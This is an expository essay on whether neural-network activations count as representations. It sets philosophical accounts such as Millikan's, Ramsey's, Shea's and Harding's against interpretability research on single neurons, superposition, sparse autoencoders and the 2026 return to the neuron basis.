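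In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that controls the tongue. That mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them only when there was food where they struck. The state therefore means something like "frog food here, now", and it is false when a pellet triggers it. On Millikan's account, the state and food only need to have gone together often enough for frogs to benefit. The account also offers an answer to the problem of the nearer cue, since light reflected from a fly does not feed a frog.

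Critics object that Millikan's method puts too much into the content. Striking at a fly helped the frog's ancestors only if the air also contained enough oxygen, the fly carried no infection and no crow was nearby. Defenders reply that the oxygen was there whether or not the frog was in that state. Millikan replies to the other two cases that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or nearby crows, so the visual system cannot have the function of signalling their absence.

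A harder case is Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them an internal state that responds to red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Pietroski wants to say that the state is about red. But the mutation spread because it helped the kimu avoid predators, so on Millikan's account the state seems to be about safety from predators.

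Any cut through a network divides it into a producer of activations and a consumer that responds to them, and training adjusts both. On Millikan's view, a producer and its consumer should fit each other, so the co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found between neighbouring layers is no objection. The monkeys' calls would likewise be useless to an animal that had never learned to respond to them.

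### Ramsey: the job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that scientists apply the word "representation" to many states that don't function as representations. He says that anyone who posits a representation should be able to explain what the state does in the system that makes it a representation rather than just another cause. He calls this the job description challenge.

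Ramsey thinks that mere detectors, such as a neuron that fires when an edge is in view and passes a signal on, do not qualify as representations. He compares them to the firing pin of a gun, which moves when someone pulls the trigger and then sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement depends reliably on the trigger, and the gun works because of that dependence, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Requiring a detector to have a function does not solve the problem, since the pin has one too. Duede's functional sense of representation requires only a mechanism with an identifiable effect on behaviour, so it would count the pin as a representation.

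By the same reasoning, the metal strip in a thermostat is a relay. A map, by contrast, lets a driver plan a route before setting out, and the route works because the lines on the map have the same arrangement as the streets. The map stands in for the town, which explains the driver's success in a way that describing the map as a cause would not. Ramsey therefore accepts internal maps and models as representations but rejects detectors. This is a serious drawback, because much of what neuroscientists call representation consists of detectors, cells that respond to one kind of thing.

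Ramsey has made a similar complaint about neural networks. In a 2017 paper that Yetman quotes, Ramsey objects that researchers count essentially any causal step between input and output as a representation, and he calls the result "an utterly vacuous outlook".

Poldrack replies that representations in both brains and networks meet Ramsey's challenge. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades. The number of possible pictures of that size is 256 to the power of about 1.5 million, too many for any system to store a separate response to each. He argues that a system that still recognises cats must have internal states that vary systematically with the structure of the world. This is a good argument that successful networks do more than memorise, but it does not fully answer Ramsey, because the states of a large set of detectors would also vary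 systematically with the world. Poldrack adds that the internal states share some of the world's structure, which is closer to what Ramsey wants. But the counting argument does not show that the system uses this structure as a stand-in for the world.

### Shea and Egan: is content in the system or in the explanation?

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, tries to count detectors as representations without counting every causal step as one. He argues that a purely neural explanation can identify the pattern of activity that causes a behaviour without explaining why that pattern leads to that behaviour. He thinks explaining this requires mentioning what the activity is about.

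His account combines two main elements, which Egan (2020) sets out in *Content is pragmatic*. The first is a task function, an outcome that the system produces across a range of inputs and circumstances and that has a suitable history. Natural selection may have favoured the outcome, learning may have reinforced it, it may have helped the organism survive, or someone may have designed the system to produce it. The second is an exploitable relation between internal states and the world, either a correlation or a correspondence in structure. In a rat's hippocampus, for instance, cells that are active together correspond to places that are close together, and the rat uses this to work out a route. The system must also process the states according to an algorithm that is crucial to achieving the outcome.

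A tree has no task that depends on the width of its rings. A thermostat does have a task, since its makers designed it to keep a room warm in varying weather, and how far its metal strip bends correlates with the temperature. But it is doubtful whether one strip closing one switch amounts to an algorithm.

The frog's state correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. Shea takes the last to be what the state represents, because the frog's task is to get food and the correlation with nutritious objects directly explains how the state helps. The correlation with small dark moving things explains this only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. On this account too, snapping at a pellet is an error.

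Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, objects that all three correlations are equally real and that the frog exploits all of them. Shea's choice gives the neatest explanation, she says, but neatness matters only to theorists. She contrasts Shea's choice with Karen Neander's work on toads, which have a similar mechanism. Neander describes the content as a moving wormlike stimulus, because the relevant cells respond to such stimuli even when they aren't food and ignore food that looks different. On Neander's account, a toad that snaps at a wormlike dummy has represented it correctly.

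Egan thinks neither description is the true one. The internal structures are real and cause the behaviour, but their content is a "gloss", a convenient shorthand that theorists use for whichever correlations interest them. Shea had anticipated this kind of objection, and replies that anyone who accepts these tasks and correlations, and agrees that they explain behaviour, has accepted everything he means by representation, so only the label is in dispute. Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, because she thinks the tasks and correlations explain the frog's successes and failures without appeal to content.

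If content is a gloss, as Egan holds, then so is error, with the awkward consequence that nothing about the frog itself settles whether it was wrong about the pellet. Similarly, if one researcher said that a direction represents water and another said that it represents smooth blue areas, both might be right, relative to what each wanted to explain. But their aims would not change which correlations hold, or which of those correlations affect the network's answers. So Shea and Egan would have reason to run many of the same experiments on a network, even if they described the results differently.

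### Whether training supplies a function

Dretske, Millikan and Shea all allow learning to create functions. Training has at least the right form to do so. Take a very simple classifier with one weight w on the water activation h, which outputs the probability p that a photograph shows a boat. With the usual loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), each photograph changes the weight by

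Δw = η(y − p)h

where y is 1 for a boat and 0 for a car, and η is a small constant. Suppose half of the photographs show boats, and p starts at 0.5 for all of them. The average change in the weight is then ¼η times the difference between the average activation for boats and the average for cars. With averages of 2.0 and 0.4, that is 0.4η. If the averages were equal, the weight would not grow at all.

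The activation therefore comes to influence the answer because it correlates with the label. This closely matches Dretske's account of C, F and M. The formula contains the label and the activation but not the water, so it does not determine what the activation has the function of indicating.

The main objection is that the function comes from the designer. An engineer chose the labels and the loss function, much as someone chose to install the doorbell. An explanation of how content arises in the first place cannot rely on functions that come from someone's intentions, since intentions already have content. On this view, a network's activations get their meaning only from people's intentions, as a doorbell's ring does.

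One possible reply is that borrowed content still counts as content. Shea explicitly allows functions that come from design, and a street map is a standard example of a representation even though all of its content comes from the people who make and read it.

A stronger reply is that the engineer chose the network's goal but not how the network would reach it. Whoever made the doorbell decided what the ringing should signal, whereas nobody decided that a direction in a middle layer should respond to water. Suppose an experimenter uses food to train a rat to press a lever when it hears a tone. On Dretske's account, some state in the rat acquires the function of indicating the tone, even though the experimenter chose both the tone and the reward. Critics can answer that the food matters to the rat, while nothing matters to the network, and Dretske traced the most basic natural functions to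 biological needs. This difference counts against the idea that networks have purposes of their own, but it does not show that the engineer supplied the content of the hidden layers.

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises two further doubts. The first is whether training is the kind of learning that can create representational functions. The second arises because networks mostly learn from texts and photographs, which are already representations made by people. Training may therefore select states for how they relate to people's depictions of boats, for example, rather than to boats themselves.

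It is also hard to say which task determines the function of a language model's internal states. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes criteria for evaluating claims about what parts of such models represent. Harding notes that developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further with a different objective, and that users prompt it to do tasks that neither stage may have targeted. She avoids the problem by having the researcher specify the task and treating what a state represents as relative to that task. This makes her criteria usable, but she intentionally leaves the objection about the designer's purpose unanswered.

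### Turning the conditions into tests

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system uses a representation. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, on paper or in her head. Or she may have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Telling these apart requires looking at how she found the way, which for a network means examining its activations.

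Harding's three criteria are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. In her invented example, BERT, a language model from Google, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has mistakenly treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test whether each criterion is met.

To test whether BERT's activations carry information about parts of speech, the researcher trains a probe to predict the part of speech from the activations and checks it on new sentences. To test whether BERT uses that information, the researcher alters an activation so that probes become less certain of the part of speech, while probes for other properties give much the same answers as before. If BERT was using the information, its performance should get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding's example is a model that has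 to continue "the man with the children". If the researcher removes information about singular and plural, the model should become less certain whether to continue with "is" or "are". If it instead switched confidently from "is" to "was", that would not be evidence that it had been using the information.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead pushes the activation towards the correct answer, so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and again leaves other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word. An experiment can therefore detect error, so error is not just a description that an observer applies after a failure.

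These tests use probes in place of the way the later layers read the activation, which nobody knows directly. Researchers cannot try every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding accepts this and treats her definitions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees, so the evidence that a state is a representation is also a matter of degree.

Yetman's version has four conditions. The state must carry information about something, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to that thing (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances). The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He argues that together these conditions are enough for representation, without claiming that all are necessary, and that some states of language models meet them. Unlike Harding, he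 does not tie representation to a single task, because a map of Toronto should help explain a driver's success on any trip across the city.

He also leaves out the possibility of error. He points out that someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and someone whose map is right only about the highways will do well by keeping to them. He concludes that correct representation does not by itself explain success, and that misrepresentation does not by itself explain failure. His examples support that conclusion, but they do not show that something can be a representation without being capable of error. The second map is wrong about the side streets, and it can be wrong about them only because it represents them.

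Leaving out error also makes the conditions easier to meet. The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about the temperature, the device uses that information to keep the room warm in all sorts of weather, and the strip is part of the mechanism that does so. The strip seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions, although Ramsey would call it a relay. Yetman may accept this, since he applies the conditions to any organised physical system. But a hidden activation that meets them may then be no more of a representation than the strip.

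*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends Harding's paper as a guide to choosing probes and interventions, but points out that there are philosophical alternatives to Harding's information-based approach. Philosophers who think content depends on structure would compare the relations among activations with the relations among the things they are supposed to represent. A network could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

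These philosophers therefore disagree on five questions about a hidden activation. Is the carrier a single unit, a direction, or a pattern across a whole layer? Does it carry information about the thing it supposedly represents? Does the rest of the network use that information, or only the researcher's probe? Can the activation be wrong, and about what? And are the activations structured like the things they are about, as the lines on a map are?

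## Neurons, directions and learned dictionaries as carriers of features

If a network represents water, some part of it must carry that representation. Researchers have proposed single units, directions that combine many units, and entries in a dictionary, a long list of directions that a second network learns from the first one's activations. The choice also affects the other conditions on representation, because testing whether the network uses its water representation requires knowing which activations to change.

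The two uses of "feature" are a particular problem when researchers count features. Those who claim that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions are counting properties of the input, such as water or snow, but those who describe a dictionary with 16,384 features are counting directions, which may not each match a property of the input. Treating the number of directions as a number of properties assumes that every direction has a content, which is the point in dispute.

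### Single neurons

Researchers often call units neurons, and in a transformer the word usually means the units inside an MLP. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) motivate examining neurons individually by noting that each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, so a single neuron might well be a meaningful variable for the layers that follow.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) cast doubt on the idea that individual neurons carry features in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that the pictures that most strongly activated each neuron they examined usually had something in common. Pictures selected in the same way for random directions in activation space seemed to have just as much in common. They concluded that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning and that individual neurons have no special status. However, they judged the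 pictures by eye, and people can find a resemblance among almost any few photographs if they look for long enough.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score instead. They assembled 63,305 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and materials to objects and scenes, many of them marked pixel by pixel. A neuron in a convolutional layer has an activation at every position in the picture. For each neuron, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded, enlarged its map of activations to the size of the picture, and marked the area above the threshold. The score for neuron k and concept c, over the whole collection, is

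IoU(k, c) = |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

where Mₖ is the area marked for the neuron and L_c is the area labelled with the concept. If the neuron's area is 1,000 pixels, water covers 1,500 and the two share 500, the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25. A neuron counted as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

That threshold is less lax than it sounds. Two areas of 1,000 pixels each would pass with only 77 pixels in common, but a neuron whose marked area is 0.5% of all pixels can't cover much of a common concept. If water fills 5% of the pixels and the neuron marks nothing but water, its score is still only 0.1.

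Bau and colleagues used the score to test the claim that single neurons are no better than random directions. They randomly rotated the axes of the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, trained here to recognise scenes. Each new "neuron" was then a mixture of the old ones. A classifier can compensate exactly for such a rotation, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the claim were true, that number should have stayed about the same.

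So training had aligned many recognisable concepts with neurons in that layer. Other directions may still be better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the principal components of the activations (the perpendicular directions along which they vary most) gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did.

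Some neurons also fit no single label. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from Google, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. It makes a poor carrier for much the same reason that "fly or pellet" was a poor content for the frog's state. If the neuron represents "cat face or car front", it is correct in both cases. Its firing in response to a car would then not be an error even if the network classified the car as a cat, though we would naturally call it one.

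Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who described the cat-and-car neuron, recalls two discouraging results from 2023 in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

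### Directions and superposition

Many researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions. The linear representation hypothesis, as Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, states it, is that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. He quotes two more specific claims from Chris Olah of Anthropic. One is that a network combines features by adding their directions together. The other is that the length of what it adds reflects the intensity of the feature, or perhaps the model's confidence that the feature is present. On this view, the activation for a harbour might be

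h = 2.0 d₁ + 1.5 d₂ + …

where d₁ is the direction for water and d₂ the direction for boats. The hypothesis does not require these directions to line up with neurons, or even to be perpendicular to each other.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, proposes that two competing forces explain why features line up with neurons in some layers and not in others. A non-linear function that acts on each unit separately favours features that line up with neurons, while a shortage of dimensions favours superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not quite perpendicular.

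For example, a layer with two dimensions might carry three features of the input, water, road and snow, each either absent (0) or present (1). Their directions have length 1 and are 120° apart: (1, 0) for water, (−0.5, 0.87) for road and (−0.5, −0.87) for snow. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A later layer reads a feature back by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

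| Present in the picture | Activation | Projections on water, road, snow | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Water and road | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Water, road and snow | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only water is present, the projections on the other two directions are −0.5 (the cosine of 120°), and the ReLU turns them into zero. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is present at a time. When water and road are both present, the projection on each of their directions is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true value. When all three are present, their directions sum to zero, so the later layer receives the same input as it would from a picture with none of them.

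Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and measure the error as the squared difference between the true value and the reading, added up over the three features. Two features are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), at a cost of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. All three are present with probability p³, at a cost of 3. The expected error is

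1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give water and road perpendicular directions and leave snow out, which gives an error of 1 whenever it snows, or p on average. At p = 0.05, the crowded arrangement has an expected error of about 0.004, against 0.05 for leaving snow out. At p = 0.5, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5, so leaving snow out is better. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained on artificial data, which used superposition when features were rare. A real layer also has far more room than this example, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

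If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, and a forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists three ways. The simplest is that the features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. If water lies along (0.71, 0.71) and road along (0.71, −0.71), two neurons hold two features without interference, and the first neuron responds to both. The network may also represent features non-linearly, or its activations may have a compositional structure that does not break down into features. So the cat-and-car neuron shows at most that neurons can be the wrong axes, not that the network has more features than neurons.

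The linear hypothesis also has difficulties. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Neighbouring days are about 51° apart. The projection on Monday's direction is then 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so that direction alone doesn't separate Tuesday from Sunday. The natural carrier is a plane, where moving forward two days is a turn of about 103°. This exception is fairly mild because, as Hewitt points out, a linear readout still works on such a ring, and a cyclic structure suits things that come in cycles.

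Hewitt's own experiments with steering vectors, which are vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, are more damaging. He found a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of them writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the vector's length. This contradicts the claim that length stands for intensity. He also found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated one. This contradicts the claim that networks combine features by addition.

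Hewitt found these vectors with an optimiser, so one obvious objection is that the model might never produce anything like them by itself. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call the usual alternatives, such as the difference between two average activations, more natural, and he asks critics to define naturalness precisely. Dretske and Millikan suggest a possible criterion. On their accounts, a state gets its content from the role that learning selected it for, and training cannot have selected an activation that never occurs. This criterion would disqualify many of Hewitt's vectors as representations, but it might also disqualify the differences between averages. Hewitt's results still show that a direction's effect on later layers does not simply get stronger as the projection grows, so a researcher who has found the water direction can't assume that doubling the projection means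 "more water".

### How a dictionary is learned

Superposition also makes features hard to find, because if they don't line up with the neurons, nobody knows in advance which directions to examine. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), also in the Transformer Circuits Thread, treats the features as an "overcomplete" basis (more directions than neurons) and relies on each feature being rarely active to recover them. Many combinations of directions could add up to a given activation, but if only a few features are active at a time, that rules out most of the combinations.

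The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, an individual researcher's published model, is a typical case. It takes an activation h of 4,096 numbers from one MLP's output and computes

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Here z is a list of 16,384 numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. E, D, b and c are weights that the autoencoder learns. Each column of D is a direction, and the corresponding number in z is the amount of that direction in the mixture.

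In the classic version, training reduces the loss

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few entries, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of D have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to match, without becoming any sparser. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z for each activation. Either way, no one specifies what any entry should respond to. Researchers run a large amount of text through the original model, save the activations, and train the autoencoder on them. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion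 weights.

After training, a researcher collects the texts that activate an entry most strongly and uses them to label it. Many entries look much easier to interpret than neurons. The method spread so quickly largely because the directions, as Goodfire describes them, often correspond to "human-understandable concepts".

### Whether dictionaries find features or make them

The loss depends on h but not on what the later layers do with h, so a dictionary entry can lower the loss even if the original network doesn't use it. Suppose water lies along (1, 0) and boats along (0, 1), and the network uses the two separately. A harbour produces h = (1, 1). A dictionary with one entry for water and one for boats rebuilds this with z = (1, 1), at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has a spare entry along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild h with a single activation of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ.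 If harbours are common, training will tend to produce a harbour entry, and a researcher may then report that the network has a harbour feature.

Real dictionaries appear to contain many such combinations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving entries from a larger one into a smaller one. Some entries improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction by adding information it had missed. Others only captured information that its existing entries already captured. Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the dictionary's own directions and found that many broke down into simpler ones. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions related to scientists, Germany and famous people.

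Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the entries of large ones are not basic units. Dictionaries of different sizes could be compared to maps at different scales, all of them accurate. This is a reasonable defence of dictionaries as tools for people, but it helps less in identifying the carriers the network itself uses, because the network does only one calculation, which either uses the harbour direction separately or does not.

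The entries an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights as well as on the size of its dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those starting weights. For one MLP in Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the entries were shared between runs. Autoencoders with the classic penalty agreed more across runs than those that keep the k largest entries. Each run might have found a different part of a very long list of real features, so the differences don't necessarily make the entries arbitrary. But in that case no single dictionary would contain the whole list, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of breaking up activations rather than a complete inventory of what the model uses. Sparse autoencoders also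 produce plausible-looking entries from networks with random weights, which is another reason not to rely on how sensible the entries look.

Another question is how much a dictionary leaves out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's residual stream at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He added that papers made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because lowering the loss takes more computing power when it is already low. His figures are for the autoencoders of 2024. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that networks encode how features combine as well as which features are present,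 and that a sum of separate directions omits how they combine.

In 2025, several groups tested whether dictionaries were at least useful, with mostly disappointing results. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of detecting concepts in language models and steering models towards them, and found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at both. Prompting was the best method for steering. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on dictionary entries under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results when it tried to detect harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

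A method can identify the right carriers without being useful. An ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples of the property it has to detect, while a dictionary is learned without them. But if dictionary entries were the variables the network uses, we'd expect probes built on them to cope especially well with unfamiliar or messy data. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage on such data, and their result is moderate evidence against the strong reading, on which a dictionary lists the network's own features.

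### Why researchers returned to neurons in 2026

Disappointment with dictionaries renewed interest in neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the entries of sparse autoencoders, so an explanation of how a model reaches an answer needs no more neurons than dictionary entries. Sparsity had been a main argument for learning a dictionary, so this finding removed much of the reason to accept the errors that a dictionary introduces.

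To follow the rest of the debate, it helps to know how a neuron works in most recent language models. It makes two weighted sums of the residual stream x, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after bending the first:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. If the gate is 3 and the up value is −2, the activation a is about 2.86 × (−2) = −5.7. If the gate is −6, SiLU gives about −0.015, so the neuron does almost nothing unless the up value is huge. The neuron adds a times w to the residual stream, where w is a vector fixed after training. When a is strongly negative, the neuron subtracts a large multiple of w, which can have a different effect from adding it. Researchers therefore often describe the two signs, or "poles", of a neuron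 separately.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay makes the boldest case for neurons as carriers of features. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the original evidence. *Zoom In* had included a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with that structure.

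This is a good argument on almost any of the philosophical accounts. If no later part of the network uses a pattern as a sign of a car, the pattern has no consumer, and calling it a hidden representation of a car was a mistake. Other features could still be in superposition.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are more direct evidence. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that had since become common, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the example of the three directions at 120°, less room makes unrelated features share neurons, but in the small versions he saw coarser neurons instead, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car, which divided into neurons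 for particular kinds as the network grew. This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results for small networks. But it comes from one family of image networks, and Cammarata both ran the experiments and judged which neurons counted as coarse.

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes much apparent polysemanticity to growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responds to text about the *Titanic* and to many seemingly unrelated texts in which the next word is "boat".

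Whether the neuron has one job depends largely on what counts as one job. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but someone who had watched it develop would see the connection. Cammarata writes that the percentage varies with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what one regards as a single thing. A shared history also doesn't settle what the neuron represents. It detects spelling at first and seems to detect a meaning by the last stage, but knowing how one led to the other doesn't establish which of them the later layers respond to.

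The essay attracted a lot of attention, some of it hostile. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed it as little more than a hunch that makes the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. The same summary reports that Cammarata attributes the cat-and-car neuron's responses to a V shape that cats and cars share. It also reports that he accepts that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is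 still an open question.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures don't really conflict. Short labels for 90% of neuron poles would be a list of parts, and someone can have a complete list of an engine's parts without knowing how it runs. Potts's complaint was stronger in October than a month later, after two groups had published measurements.

### The measurements of November 2026

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or "experts". They first tested how many neurons matter at any moment by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

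Next they asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations by the part it had played rather than by the topic of the text. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that had by far the largest effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's activation on each token. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, these simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

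The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks because random text is an easy contrast. The description "boats" would pass even if the neuron responded to water, since random passages rarely mention either. The simulation is a harder test, and the specially written text is harder still, because text based on a wrong description would be unlikely to produce record activations. These results are much better evidence than a person's impression that the top examples look alike.

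Later work casts more doubt on the sparsity figure. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of dense models (which use every neuron for every token), larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. A person can't read an explanation that mentions 286,000 neurons for one token, whatever share of the model's neurons that is.

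inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%. And Bushnaq's warning about small-looking losses applies to neurons too. A rise of 2.9% is small next to the loss of an untrained model, but it could still correspond to a good deal of training.

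Earlier studies mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream, working partly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, a technique for finding the words that an intermediate activation favours. One neuron in layer 28 adds the token "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems clearly polysemantic if judged only by these inputs. It adds "John" with a negative activation, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

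Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They also switched off neurons involved in recalling facts. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons were generally related to the fact.

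Their approach resembles Millikan's because it judges a neuron's content by the effect on whatever comes next, and this can change the content a great deal. The John neuron would be about password crackers and evangelists if judged by its inputs, but its output makes it about only the name they share, which is a word rather than a man. The 1% figure counts only unrelated concepts added at the same moment, so a neuron could still use its two poles to add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

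In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. These results are respectable for components that needed no special training, and better than those of dictionaries in the 2025 comparisons, although the tasks and models differ.

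### Different carriers in different places

Features may be carried by directions in one part of a network and by neurons in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that transformers working near full capacity compress features in something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Finally, she notes that VPD, a method from Goodfire for dividing a model's weights into working parts, finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

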